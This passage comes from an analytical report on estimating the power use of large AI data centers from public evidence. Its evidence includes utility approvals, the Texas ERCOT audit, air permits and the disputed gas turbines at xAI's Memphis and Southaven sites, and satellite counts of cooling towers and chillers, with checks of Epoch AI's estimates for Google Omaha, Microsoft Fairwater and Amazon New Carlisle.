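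Much less is public about grid power for Colossus 2. In 2025 MLGW said that xAI had not made a final request for the site. In August 2026 the TVA board approved more than 100 MW for it without disclosing the terms. On November 29 Elon Musk wrote that a new connection would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". Voltgrid News notes that this is up to ten times the approved minimum and that TVA has not confirmed it.

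The two statements don't necessarily conflict. In their 2024 letter to the board, the opponents also described xAI's request for 150 MW as power "exceeding 100 megawatts", so 100 MW may be the threshold above which the board has to vote. If so, the figure is nearly useless as an estimate of size. Musk's figure is also a plan, since the post described a connection still in progress.

### Confidential contracts and unfamiliar names

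The TVA approval named the customer as MZX Tech LLC, an affiliate that owns the land under Colossus 2, rather than xAI or SpaceX. Someone searching TVA's records for the parent company could easily miss the approval, and would have to compare it with land ownership to see the link. MZX Tech will also buy power directly from TVA, so future MLGW bills will not show how much it uses.

Developers and utilities have reasons to keep such records confidential. A developer that reveals its identity early may have to pay more for land. A competitor that knows a site's power contract can estimate the size of the cluster and the cost of running it. Utilities negotiate special prices with their largest customers and don't want the next customer to know what the last one paid. Grid operators also have rules that protect customers' data. ERCOT, for instance, merges any group with fewer than five customers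 into an "Other" category before it publishes a breakdown by utility.

State regulators make some of this information public, because a utility that builds power plants or lines for one customer may pass the cost on to everyone else. To supply Meta's Hyperion site, the utility Entergy Louisiana had to ask the Louisiana Public Service Commission for permission to build three gas plants with a combined capacity of about 2,260 MW. The application made the scale of the project public, even though the service agreement between Entergy and Meta's subsidiary, Laidley LLC, is confidential. The plants' capacity is only a rough guide to the site's load, because a utility needs some capacity in reserve and can also serve a new customer from plants it already has.

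How much the public learns from a request depends partly on how thoroughly the regulator examines it. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the utility DTE asked Michigan's commission for an expedited decision on a data center in Saline Township and promised that other customers' rates would not go up. A quick decision leaves residents and researchers less time to demand documents. Even a full hearing would focus on costs and reliability, so it would be unlikely to reveal the number of accelerators.

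### What the Texas audit collects

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility commission to verify every data center seeking a connection before letting it proceed. The order produced a far more detailed set of records than the queue. In a presentation to the commission, ERCOT (2026) listed the documents it could request from developers:

- purchase orders and delivery schedules for equipment that takes at least 18 months to arrive
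- deeds or leases for the site
- organizational charts and ownership documents
- a binding contract with the customer who will use the power, if this isn't the developer

Developers must also disclose any substantially similar requests they have made, which addresses the duplicates in the queue. ERCOT can inspect some sites due to energize before April 2027. Abbott's order also covered expected power and water needs, on-site generation and cooling technology, which outside analysts try to infer from permits and images.

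The public will probably get more reliable totals from this, but not the details of individual sites, which will probably stay with the state. Weber (2026) reported in *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* that ERCOT released its survey questions in September. The answers go to ERCOT through the utilities, and it plans to file two summary reports on December 10. Only a confidential version of one of them will identify the projects that failed to respond. When ERCOT decided in September which projects had provisionally qualified for Batch Zero, it sent the results to each project's utility, according to its *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026).

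The audit has also made satellite images of Texas sites harder to interpret. ERCOT stopped approving the energization of data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more until it finishes checking them. In August, 17 projects with a planned peak of 6,608 MW had completed every other ERCOT step. A finished building at one of these sites could have chillers, generators and a substation but no permission to draw power from the grid. Epoch AI usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which could be too early for these sites.

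### Consumption data and grid disturbances

Meter readings would be the best evidence that a data center is operating. Utilities have them, and ERCOT must also have consumption data for individual large loads, because it adds up their separate monthly peaks. A regulator with access to those figures could see when a new site started up, how quickly its consumption grew and whether it later went idle. The readings would not include any power generated behind the meter, and they would not by themselves show what the computers were doing.

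Researchers and residents have no general right to these readings. They are more likely to get them from a publicly owned utility such as MLGW than from a private one, and the Memphis bills show how much they can learn from a few documents. But each bill gives only a monthly total, which hides the hour-by-hour changes that a meter records.

Grid disturbances could also help show how much power a data center uses. When a fault on a power line makes the voltage dip, a data center may switch to batteries or generators to protect its equipment, and its demand on the grid disappears almost instantly. The site would have been drawing at least as much power as the size of the drop. In June 2026, ERCOT warned that four groups of large loads could together cut demand by more than 3.2 GW in such an event, according to Data Center Frontier. That figure describes a possible drop, so it doesn't prove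 that the sites were drawing 3.2 GW.

Even if a sudden loss of demand occurred, outsiders would struggle to trace it to a particular data center. The loss would slightly raise the frequency of the electricity supply across the whole grid, and a sensor at an ordinary wall socket could detect the change. But a power plant or factory can also disturb the frequency, and ERCOT's warning covered groups of sites. To find the source, an analyst would need measurements from many places or data from the grid operator.

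ERCOT's information about these sites is also incomplete. By August it had reviewed 290 models of how large loads behave in a disturbance, and only about 18% were acceptable on first review. A pending rule would require developers of computing sites to check their models against tests of the actual hardware. It would also require ERCOT to review later equipment changes that could affect how a site responds to a voltage dip, which would give ERCOT a record of some upgrades made entirely indoors.

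## Permits for turbines, generators and buildings

A company that generates its own electricity can keep much of its power use out of utility records, but it normally needs an air permit for diesel generators and gas turbines. These machines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, as well as carbon monoxide, formaldehyde and fine particles. Under the federal Clean Air Act, states run permit programs for new sources of this pollution, and companies generally have to get a permit before they start building. An air permit is one of the few public documents in which a company has to list its power equipment machine by machine.

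### What an air permit contains

A permit application normally gives the number of generators or turbines, the model and power rating of each, the pollution controls, the owner and the address. Epoch AI often finds blueprints and the number of planned buildings in the same file. The applicant also has to estimate the site's emissions, which depend on how many hours the machines run.

Those hours are usually a legal limit rather than a forecast. Regulators assess a site's potential to emit, the most pollution it could produce in a year under its permit. A gas turbine plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year counts as a major source, and its owner must model the effect on local air and install the best available pollution controls. A company can often avoid these requirements by accepting a limit on its hours or emissions. Backup generators may run far less than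 their permit allows, because the operator needs them only for tests and outages.

Emissions limits are also a poor guide to a site's size. In March 2026, Mississippi regulators approved 41 turbines at xAI's power plant in Southaven, which supplies Colossus 2. The permit allows 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year for about 1,200 MW of capacity. According to the *Complaint* (2026) in the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI, 27 other turbines already at the site could emit about 1,700 tons a year with only 495 MW of capacity. That is about ten times as much per megawatt, and different pollution controls could account for most of the gap.

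### Turning a list of machines into megawatts

The basic calculation multiplies the number of machines by their rating. Cleanview lists the turbines in the Southaven permit as 17 Titan 130s of 16.5 MW, 16 Titan 350s of 35 MW and eight PE6000s of 50 MW:

(17 × 16.5) + (16 × 35) + (8 × 50) = 1,240.5 MW

The permit describes planned power. In mid-May 2026, two months after the approval, xAI had installed none of the permitted machines. Its 1.3 GW of on-site power came from about 59 temporary turbines that the permit didn't cover. An analyst who had only the permit would have estimated the site's capacity roughly correctly but misidentified the machines supplying it.

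Ratings for the same model can also differ. In September 2025, xAI's consultants told Mississippi regulators that 18 turbines (seven SMT-130s, one M35 and ten TM2500s) would have a combined output of 400.5 MW. That total matches exactly if the models are rated at 16.5, 35 and 25 MW respectively. The NAACP relied on a December email from the same consultants and used lower ratings of 13 MW for an SMT-130, 25 MW for the M35, and 22 or 25 MW for a TM2500. The 27 turbines on site by the end of the year total 495 MW at the lower ratings and 566 MW at the higher ones. Weather may explain part of the difference, because gas turbines produce less power in hot air.

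Estimating a data center's power from its backup generators requires an assumption about how much of the site they protect. Suppose a permit lists 50 diesel generators of 3 MW each, or 150 MW in total. If they have to power the whole site during an outage, facility power is at most 150 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.4, IT power is at most 107 MW. If five of the generators are spares, the limits fall to 135 MW for the facility and 96 MW for IT.

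This method underestimates the site's power demand if the generators cover only part of the load, which Epoch AI finds increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. One likely reason is that a company training a model can save its progress and resume after an outage, so it may provide backup power only for cooling, storage and networking. If the 50 generators covered half the load, the site would need 300 MW, twice the estimate. Epoch AI therefore checks generator totals against other evidence.

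The capacity of turbines that run all the time can be misleading in the same way. The 12 turbines now at the first Colossus site total 198 MW, at 16.5 MW each, but the site also has at least 150 MW of grid power.

### Building, water and tax records

A data center may need several other permits, depending on its design. The Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Data Centers* lists the factors that determine which ones, including the water source, cooling technology, backup equipment and fuel storage. Even the set of permits a company applies for is therefore a clue to what it plans to build.

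Building records are most useful for dates and ownership. For example, a Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation record lists Abilene DC9, LLC as the owner of a single-story data center building of 126,425 square feet, with an estimated cost of $180 million, a start date of April 9, 2026, and a completion date of June 18, 2027. Floor area is a weak basis for estimating power because an AI rack can use ten times as much electricity as an ordinary one.

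Water permits can contain more direct evidence. A permit document for Google's data center in Omaha gives the flow of water through its cooling towers, which an analyst can convert into an amount of heat. But the volume in a document may include water for other customers. The Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation (2025) described a planned wastewater recycling plant in Memphis that would produce up to 13 million gallons a day. The water would go to a TVA power plant and a Nucor steel mill as well as Colossus, so an analyst can't tell from the total how much Colossus needs.

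Local governments also sign tax-abatement agreements, which lower a project's property taxes. These commonly describe the property, the company's promised investment and the schedule. Epoch AI used one to research Goodnight, a data center that Crusoe is developing.

### Counting the turbines in Memphis

xAI announced Colossus in June 2024 with little information about how it would power the site, and residents soon noticed gas turbines there. On August 1, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that later represented the NAACP in court, asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits. The department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis, found none. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* gives a timeline of the dispute from the opponents' side. According to the NAACP, the site had 16 turbines that month, with a capacity of about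 105 MW.

xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit to run 15 turbines. On March 31, a photographer flew over the site for the Law Center and found 35. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025) made the count public on April 9. The NAACP later put the capacity of the 35 turbines at 421 MW, about 170 MW more than the 15 in the application would provide.

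Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, responded that only 15 of the turbines were running. The Law Center arranged another flight later that month, this time with a thermal camera, and reported that the images showed more than 30 in operation. The first flight could establish only how many turbines xAI had installed, so the second was needed to test the mayor's claim.

The Shelby County Health Department approved the permit for 15 turbines on July 2, 2025. Other turbines were still in use that day, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). By October 19, the Federation of American Scientists could see only 12 in a satellite image. The department's *Public Notice*, from around April 2026, supports that count, since it records a request by xAI's affiliate CTC Property LLC to reduce the number of permitted turbines from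 15 to 12.

County records show no permit on file in August 2024. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025 and received approval in July, so none of its 35 turbines had a permit in April 2025. *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) supports the same sequence. The records contradict the Federation's account that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and had exceeded that number by April 2025.

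The Law Center's timeline also incorrectly places the removal of all the unpermitted turbines right after a legal warning on June 17. In a July 2 statement, the Law Center itself objected to turbines not covered by the permit that were still in use. xAI probably removed them gradually over the summer and fall.

### From Memphis to Southaven

In March 2025, xAI gave the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) documents about possible turbines at Colossus 2, its second Memphis site. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Musk’s xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025), the company was considering 40 to 90 turbines. The Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, said in May that no turbines would be sited in Memphis. In July, xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech bought a former power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, about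 a mile from Colossus 2.

Analysts could infer the arrangement from the equipment missing at Colossus 2. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) found cooling equipment in their images but no substation or turbines. They identified the power source as the Southaven plant and also identified the lines connecting it to the data center. They published this in September, two months before the noise complaints that the Law Center describes as the first public sign of the turbines.

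Their account of the turbines is less certain. They reported seven 35 MW turbines in operation, for a total of 245 MW, but the consultants' emails to regulators that month listed only one turbine with that rating. By the consultants' figures, seven TM2500s would total 175 MW and seven SMT-130s about 116 MW.

The plant then grew quickly. Gizmodo's *xAI Got Sued Over Its Gas Turbines, so It Naturally Added More* reported that regulators had counted 46 temporary turbines in May 2026. Gaffney's *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* reported that they had counted 69 by July.

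| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven | Capacity | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | 3 | | Consultants' emails, in the complaint by the NAACP |
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | 400.5 MW | Aerial photographs and consultants' emails, same complaint |
| January 3, 2026 | 27 | 495 MW | Aerial photographs and consultants' emails, same complaint |
| Early May 2026 | 46 | | State regulators, reported by Gizmodo |
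| May 13, 2026 | 59 | About 1,300 MW | Satellite image, counted by Cleanview |
| July 2026 | 69 | About 1,775 MW | State regulators, reported by Gaffney |

The two counts from May might differ because xAI was still adding turbines, or because the regulators' information was out of date. The later turbines were also larger: the 27 averaged about 18 MW each and the 69 about 26 MW. Someone who counted 69 turbines in July but assumed the earlier average would have estimated 1,265 MW, nearly 30% too low.

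Turbine capacity can exceed the data center's load, because a site without a grid connection needs spare machines for breakdowns and maintenance and may install turbines before the computers that will use them. Epoch AI's June estimate for Colossus 2 implies about 1,320 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4, well below July's turbine capacity of 1,775 MW. On October 31, 2025, a thermal camera showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running.

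### The dispute over "temporary" turbines

xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality in July 2025 that it could install the Southaven turbines without permits. The department agreed four days later, on two conditions: each turbine had to stay on a flatbed trailer, and it had to leave within twelve months. The first three arrived on August 1, so under the state's own conditions they could not stay past the end of July 2026 without a permit.

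Regulators in both states distinguished temporary machines from permanent power plants. The Mississippi department argued that federal requirements for "mobile" turbines don't apply to temporary sources, according to DeSoto County News. In Memphis, the Health Department classified temporary turbines as "nonroad engines" outside its permit rules, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned online guide to the documents. The NAACP and another group appealed, but a local board dismissed the appeal as moot in December 2025.

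The NAACP argues that a turbine on a trailer is still stationary under federal rules because it doesn't move while it works. It also argues that Mississippi's air pollution plan has no exemption for equipment that stays less than a year. As evidence that xAI intended to stay, it points to construction visible around the turbines, including concrete pads and at least ten transformers.

EPA revised its standards for turbines in January 2026. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center, the agency stated that even portable and temporary turbines need permits. The rule was general, and the NAACP stated in its April complaint that neither EPA nor Mississippi was pursuing xAI in court over the Southaven turbines. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* therefore overstated EPA's action when it reported that the agency had found xAI in violation of federal law.

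The NAACP sued in April 2026 and in May asked the court to shut down the turbines. The US Justice Department then sided with xAI, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. In October, Judge Debra Brown allowed the department to join the case but refused to let it end the lawsuit on its own authority, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

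On October 30, Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), which summarizes reports by CNBC and TechCrunch. The ruling removed one of xAI's main defenses, but Brown did not decide whether the company had broken the law.

The lawsuit has also given outsiders better evidence about the site. The NAACP attached consultants' emails to its complaint that record when turbines arrived and what models they were. In response to the request for a shutdown, xAI said its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines, according to Cleanview. xAI had a reason to stress its dependence, but the statement is consistent with the fact that Colossus 2 had no utility supply at the time.

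### What on-site power hides and reveals

Behind-the-meter power is missing from grid records, and its permits can be hard to find. The power plant may be in a different state from the computers and under a different company's name, so a search at the data center's address may find nothing.

Outsiders can see and hear turbines, and analysts can identify their exhaust stacks and air filters from above. The air permit should also list the turbines, but only if the regulator requires one. At Southaven, a state exemption let xAI bring in 27 turbines before it applied for a permit in January 2026.

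Turbine suppliers can partly replace the utility as an independent source of information about a data center's power. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company that rents out turbines, had orders for about 1,700 MW in September 2025. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues attributed 1,140 MW (67%) to xAI. According to The Decoder, SpaceX's stock market filing later disclosed plans to buy $2.8 billion of turbines over three years, including $2 billion of mobile ones. Both figures indicate the scale of the company's plans, but not how much power a particular site uses.

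Many other developers want to generate their own power. The Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers, about 100 times the Southaven plant's capacity in July. This count covers proposals, so it should be read with the same caution as the Texas grid queue. The group, which studies the pollution from these projects, also estimates that about a quarter of the power for the data centers Anthropic has contracted will come from on-site gas.

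Batteries leave fewer documents because they burn no fuel and so don't need an air permit. They are still visible from above. Cleanview counted 119 Tesla Megapacks (large battery units) at the first Colossus site. But batteries store electricity from other sources, so an analyst shouldn't add their capacity to that of the turbines and the grid.

### Shell companies and confidential talks

Like the TVA approval for Colossus 2, permits are often in the name of an unfamiliar company. CTC Property LLC leased the first Colossus site on March 22, 2024, more than ten weeks before xAI announced the project. North Carolina's air pollution file for a data center in Caldwell County is under the name Tapaha Dynamics, LLC.

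The paperwork can also help connect these companies to their owners. Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, was authorized to sign air pollution documents for MZX Tech. CTC Property used the same mailing address in Lakeway, Texas, as xAI, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*. Researchers can check these leads against land and court records, since a shared signatory or address doesn't prove ownership.

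Nondisclosure agreements with officials can keep a project secret before there are any permits to find. A developer may ask officials to sign one before telling them who will use the site or how much power and water it will need. The officials then can't answer residents' questions, even if they are already negotiating over land or taxes. In Memphis, local officials negotiated with xAI behind closed doors for months before the project's announcement, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center, though that doesn't establish that they signed a nondisclosure agreement. Even city council members later said they had learned of the project from the press.

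Legislators in several US states proposed restrictions on these agreements in 2025 and 2026. Such laws could make a developer's identity public earlier, but they would not require it to disclose how many accelerators it plans to install. A major air permit still has a public stage even when the developer has an agreement with officials. In Mississippi, regulators must make information about the application available for public comment. The public had less than eight weeks between xAI's application for 41 turbines at Southaven and the state's approval, and 27 other turbines were already on the site.

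## Estimating power from cooling equipment

Cooling equipment indicates how much electricity a data center can use, wherever the electricity comes from. A site may draw power from the grid, from turbines in another state, or from both, but its computers turn that power into heat on site because chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy.

If the cooling system removes less heat than the machines produce, the temperature rises until the chips slow down or shut off. So the most heat a site can remove is an upper limit on the power its computers can use for long.

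Most of the equipment that sets this limit has to stand outdoors because it releases hot air or water vapor. Epoch AI explains that AI racks produce too much heat for an operator to blow it out through the sides of the building. Amazon's data centers are the main exception.

### Towers, chillers and dry coolers

| Equipment | How it gets rid of heat | View from above |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | Warm water meets outside air, and some of it evaporates | Blocks with a few large fans |
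| Air-cooled chiller | A refrigeration machine blows outside air over its own coils | Boxes with a grid of many smaller fans |
| Dry cooler | Fans blow air over sealed pipes of warm water | Rows of fans, sometimes as large as a tower's |
| Air-cooled condenser | Fans blow air over sealed pipes of refrigerant, which turns from gas to liquid | Much like a dry cooler |

A fan in a cooling tower can remove much more heat than one in a dry cooler because the tower evaporates water. The air leaving the tower carries heat in its water vapor as well as in its higher temperature, whereas a dry cooler only warms the air. An analyst who mistakes one for the other can get the power wrong by a factor of several, even with a correct fan count.

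Images taken on cold days can help distinguish cooling towers from dry coolers, because a working tower often gives off a visible plume and a dry cooler doesn't. Permits can also help, since a dry cooler loses no water to the air and so needs far less water.

### Epoch AI's cooling model

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and used regression to predict how much heat a unit can remove, based on its type, number of fans, fan diameter and floor area. Its published curve for air-cooled chillers uses the number of fans, and cooling towers have a separate model.

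Two formulas then convert cooling into power:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lights. The cooling capacity should therefore fall between IT power and facility power, which puts the overhead between 1 and the peak PUE.

According to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems*, the cooling system typically takes 60–80% of the electricity that doesn't go to IT equipment. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a data center uses another 0.4 MW for each megawatt of IT power, of which 0.08 to 0.16 MW would go to electrical losses, lighting and other non-cooling uses. If all of that ends up as heat inside the building, the chillers have to remove roughly 1.08 to 1.16 MW of heat per megawatt of IT power. A cooling tower that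 serves indoor chillers has to remove more, because it also gets rid of the heat from the chillers' compressors.

The default peak PUEs, 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, come from industry averages. Epoch AI cites an average ordinary PUE of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW, and 1.09 for Google's in 2025. Air cooling usually requires a higher PUE than evaporative cooling, so misidentifying the equipment can skew estimates from the second formula as well as the first.

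Even when a cooling unit is correctly identified, its capacity varies with operating conditions, including the temperatures of the water and the outside air. Johnson Controls advertises an air-cooled chiller with "up to" 3.5 MW of cooling, so a hundred of them would provide at most 350 MW. With a cooling overhead of 1.1 and a peak PUE of 1.4, that supports at most 318 MW of IT power and 445 MW of facility power.

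An analyst would normally know a chiller's size and fans, but not its model. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be between half and twice the estimated capacity, which in this example would mean 159 to 636 MW of IT power. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Technical progress could also bias estimates downward. Johnson Controls claims up to 20% more capacity in a given space than competing products, so a curve fitted to older catalogs would underestimate the capacity of a site full of new machines.

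### Google's cooling towers in Omaha

Epoch AI uses Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, to illustrate the cooling-tower model. In a satellite image of one building, it counted seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and it reported a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. It compared this result with a permit document that gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute.

NDEE, Nebraska's environmental regulator, drafted the *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025) for an air permit. Cooling towers affect air quality because they release fine droplets that leave mineral particles behind when they dry. The towers at Omaha account for 5.07 of the 7.49 tons of particles that the site could emit in a year.

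Engineers measure a cooling tower's capacity in tons. One cooling tower ton is 15,000 British thermal units (BTU) of heat per hour, or 4,396 watts, and the usual assumption is a flow of three gallons per minute for each ton:

144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

That is within 1% of the model's 210.5 MW, and Epoch AI presents it as an almost exact match, but the two figures don't describe the same equipment. The 144,480 gallons per minute is the total for 14 towers in two buildings, or 5,160 for each of their 28 fans. The seven towers in the image would circulate 72,240 gallons per minute, which converts to 106 MW.

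Either the model's estimate was double what it should be, or 210.5 MW is its result for both buildings and Epoch AI attached it to a picture of one. The second explanation is more likely, because Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts IT power at 79 MW per building, and no operator would install 210 MW of cooling for that. Backup power for the first building is also well below 210 MW. NDEE lists 41 diesel generators there, and their fuel consumption implies just under 120 MW of electricity if they are 40% efficient.

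The corrected figures can be used to calculate electrical power. The table uses an assumed cooling overhead of 1.1, the midpoint of its range, and Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.2 for Google.

| Step | One building, 7 towers | Two buildings, 14 towers |
|---|---|---|
| Water flow, gallons per minute | 72,240 | 144,480 |
| Cooling tower tons | 24,080 | 48,160 |
| Cooling capacity | 106 MW | 212 MW |
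| IT power (÷ 1.1) | 96 MW | 192 MW |
| Facility power (× 1.2) | 115 MW | 231 MW |
| Epoch AI's estimate of IT power | 79 MW | 158 MW |

The calculated IT power is about 20% above Epoch AI's estimate. One spare tower per building could account for most of the difference. Six towers would remove 91 MW of heat, and dividing that by a cooling overhead of 1.15 would give 79 MW of IT power.

The conversion also depends on how much the towers cool the water, which the permit doesn't give. Three gallons of water weigh about 25 pounds, so a flow of three gallons per minute is about 1,500 pounds an hour. One BTU is the heat that changes the temperature of a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit, so removing 15,000 BTU per hour from that flow cools it by 10°F. If Google's towers cool the water by 15°F, the same flow removes 50% more heat. The permit is good evidence of the number of towers and the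 size of the pumps, but it doesn't measure the building's heat.

Tower counts also show how installed capacity grows. In July 2024, Epoch AI saw three towers at the second building, enough to remove about 45 MW of heat according to the permit's figures. It judged the building operational in November, when the surrounding equipment looked newly completed.

Permits can reveal cooling equipment before satellites can photograph it. The Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's July 2026 notice, *Westwood Solutions LLC*, titled with the name on the Google site's permits, lists another 24 proposed cooling towers with two cells each (a cell is the section under one fan). If the new cells match the old ones, they could remove 363 MW of heat. At the first two buildings' ratio of cooling to IT power, that would support about 270 MW of computers.

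Epoch AI projects only 158 MW for the two buildings still to come. Google may be planning more than Epoch AI expects, but the new towers could also be smaller, or some of them could be for the third building, which was nearly finished in May.

### How Fairwater came out at 1.5 gigawatts

Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin has long rows of large round fans, which Epoch AI at first took for cooling towers. On that assumption, the model estimated 1.5 GW, which Epoch AI recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI later learned that the equipment was air-cooled condensers.

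Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes the equipment slightly differently. Pipes carry hot water to "fins" on each side of the data center, where 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, cool it before it returns. Because the pipes contain water and not refrigerant, "condensers" is probably a less accurate term than "dry coolers", which Glenn Lockwood uses in his online notes on the site. Neither type evaporates water, so the model would have been wrong about both for the same reason.

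Omaha's figures show how the mistake could produce a number like 1.5 GW. Each cooling tower fan there handles about 7.6 MW of heat by the permit's figures. At that rate, 172 fans would remove 1,300 MW, or about 1,600 MW if capacity rises with the area of the fan. (At the 15 MW per fan implied by Epoch AI's Omaha caption, Fairwater would have come out at 2.6 GW or more, which is another reason to think that the caption covers two buildings.)

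Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building's IT power at 369 MW. It relies on company disclosures, regulatory filings and other evidence, and doesn't list the cooling model among its methods. If all 172 fans serve that building, each removes roughly 2.4 MW of heat, about a third of what a smaller fan in Omaha removes.

Other published figures are much closer to the new estimate than to 1.5 GW. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* reported a capacity of 337.6 MW, and Lockwood matched the site to a planned 450 MW project. At a peak PUE of 1.2, Epoch AI's 369 MW of IT power would correspond to 443 MW for the whole facility, so Lockwood's 450 MW may be facility power.

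Epoch AI has also cut its public estimate for the first Fairwater building by more than half. Its *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) put each building at around a gigawatt of total power, but warned that the Fairwater figures were more speculative than its others.

Side views make this kind of mistake less likely. Epoch AI uses drone footage to identify exact types of cooling equipment. It combined such footage with the cooling model for a related site in Georgia, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates 636 MW of IT power across four buildings there.

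Even a perfect count of the Wisconsin fans would miss the servers that the closed loop doesn't cool. Microsoft says the loop serves over 90% of the data center's capacity. The rest consists of ordinary servers cooled by outdoor air, with water used only on the hottest days.

Analysts also can't assume that a company uses the same cooling everywhere. Google has evaporative towers in Omaha but plans air cooling in Wilbarger County, Texas, according to ITPro's *Google talks up new Texas data center that uses minimal water*.

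### Amazon's air-cooled buildings

The cooling model can't estimate power for Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, one of the largest AI data centers in the United States, because the site has no external cooling plant like those in Omaha or Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes its system as "direct air-based cooling", in which outside air cools the machines without a chiller or cooling tower. Epoch AI still lists the exact cooling type as unknown.

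Epoch AI excludes Amazon's buildings from its model because their cooling system is hard to analyze from directly above. Instead, it estimates 1,037 MW of IT power at New Carlisle from satellite images, permits, the efficiency of the chips and outside reporting.

The estimate for the planned expansion at New Carlisle relies on an air permit that suggests a total of 2.3 GW of facility power. Dividing by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives about 1,920 MW of IT power, close to the 1,925 MW that Epoch AI projects for early 2028. The accuracy of this result depends on the permit. At most sites an analyst can compare the permitted generators with the chillers, but satellite images of New Carlisle can't be used to separately estimate how much heat the buildings can remove. They only show whether the roofs and generators are finished.

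Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as racks use more power. The newest buildings may already be different, since Epoch AI's construction notes for Buildings 17 and 18 mention unfinished cooling units beside them. If Amazon moves to external chillers, its future sites will be easier to measure than its current ones.

Another way to do without fans is to discharge warm water into a river. Epoch AI mentions this as a possibility, but it can harm aquatic life, and US law regulates it. A company that used this method to hide a data center's size would still leave some trace, because it would need a large water intake and outlet.

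### Spare units, weather and rented chillers

Operators install spare cooling units so that a breakdown or repair doesn't force them to shut down computers. The spares look the same as the others. If a building needs ten chillers and has twelve, counting all twelve overestimates its power by 20%. Counting chillers can underestimate the power of a site still under construction, because the operator may not have installed them all yet.

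A chiller removes less heat on a hot day because heat moves more slowly from its coils to the air when their temperatures are close. Designers plan for the hottest days they expect, so a data center in the United Arab Emirates will need more chillers per megawatt than one in Wisconsin. An analyst who assumes that each chiller has the same capacity in the Emirates as in Wisconsin will overestimate the Emirati site's power. The capacity of cooling towers also depends on humidity, because water evaporates more slowly into damp air.

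Mobile chillers are harder to account for. An operator in a hurry can rent chillers on trailers and run them until the permanent plant is ready. From above, they can look like storage containers, and they may arrive and leave between two detailed images. Analysts will underestimate installed power if they miss these chillers, and overestimate it if they count them together with the permanent plant that is about to replace them.

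The first Colossus data center has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so an analyst has to estimate each group separately. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, and considers this in line with the published 300 MW. This is a weak test of the method because the top of the range is 2.5 times the bottom. The 300 MW was also only the planned grid supply, which excludes the gas turbines on the site.

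The Federation points out that satellite images don't show how fast cooling fans are turning, but they can sometimes show that the fans are turning. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* cited colored motion artifacts on cooling tower fans as evidence that a building at Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia was operating. Many satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade appears in a slightly different place in each color and leaves a colored fringe. These fringes could help where nobody can fly a thermal drone, but a fan can spin while the computers inside are almost idle.

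## How accurate outside estimates have been

Errors about what is on a site today are easier to limit than errors about what will be there next year, because analysts can see whether the cooling equipment is there. A forecast also depends on builders, suppliers and regulators keeping to a schedule. At the largest American sites, estimates of installed power have mostly come within a few tens of percent of the best available figures. Five forecasts that Epoch AI published in November 2025 were much less accurate, and all five predicted dates that were too early.

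### Testing the cooling model

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases and describes its model's estimates for them as near-perfect. In other cases it had only a reference value, such as the IT power implied by a known number of accelerators, and the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value.

There are only two true checks, and one of them appears to be Google's Omaha site, where the figures match only if the model's figure covers both buildings. Even if the cooling figure were perfect, converting it to IT power could introduce error.

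The reference values are also estimates. Epoch AI calculates IT power from the number of accelerators using assumptions about the servers and the network, so a close match shows that two of its models agree.

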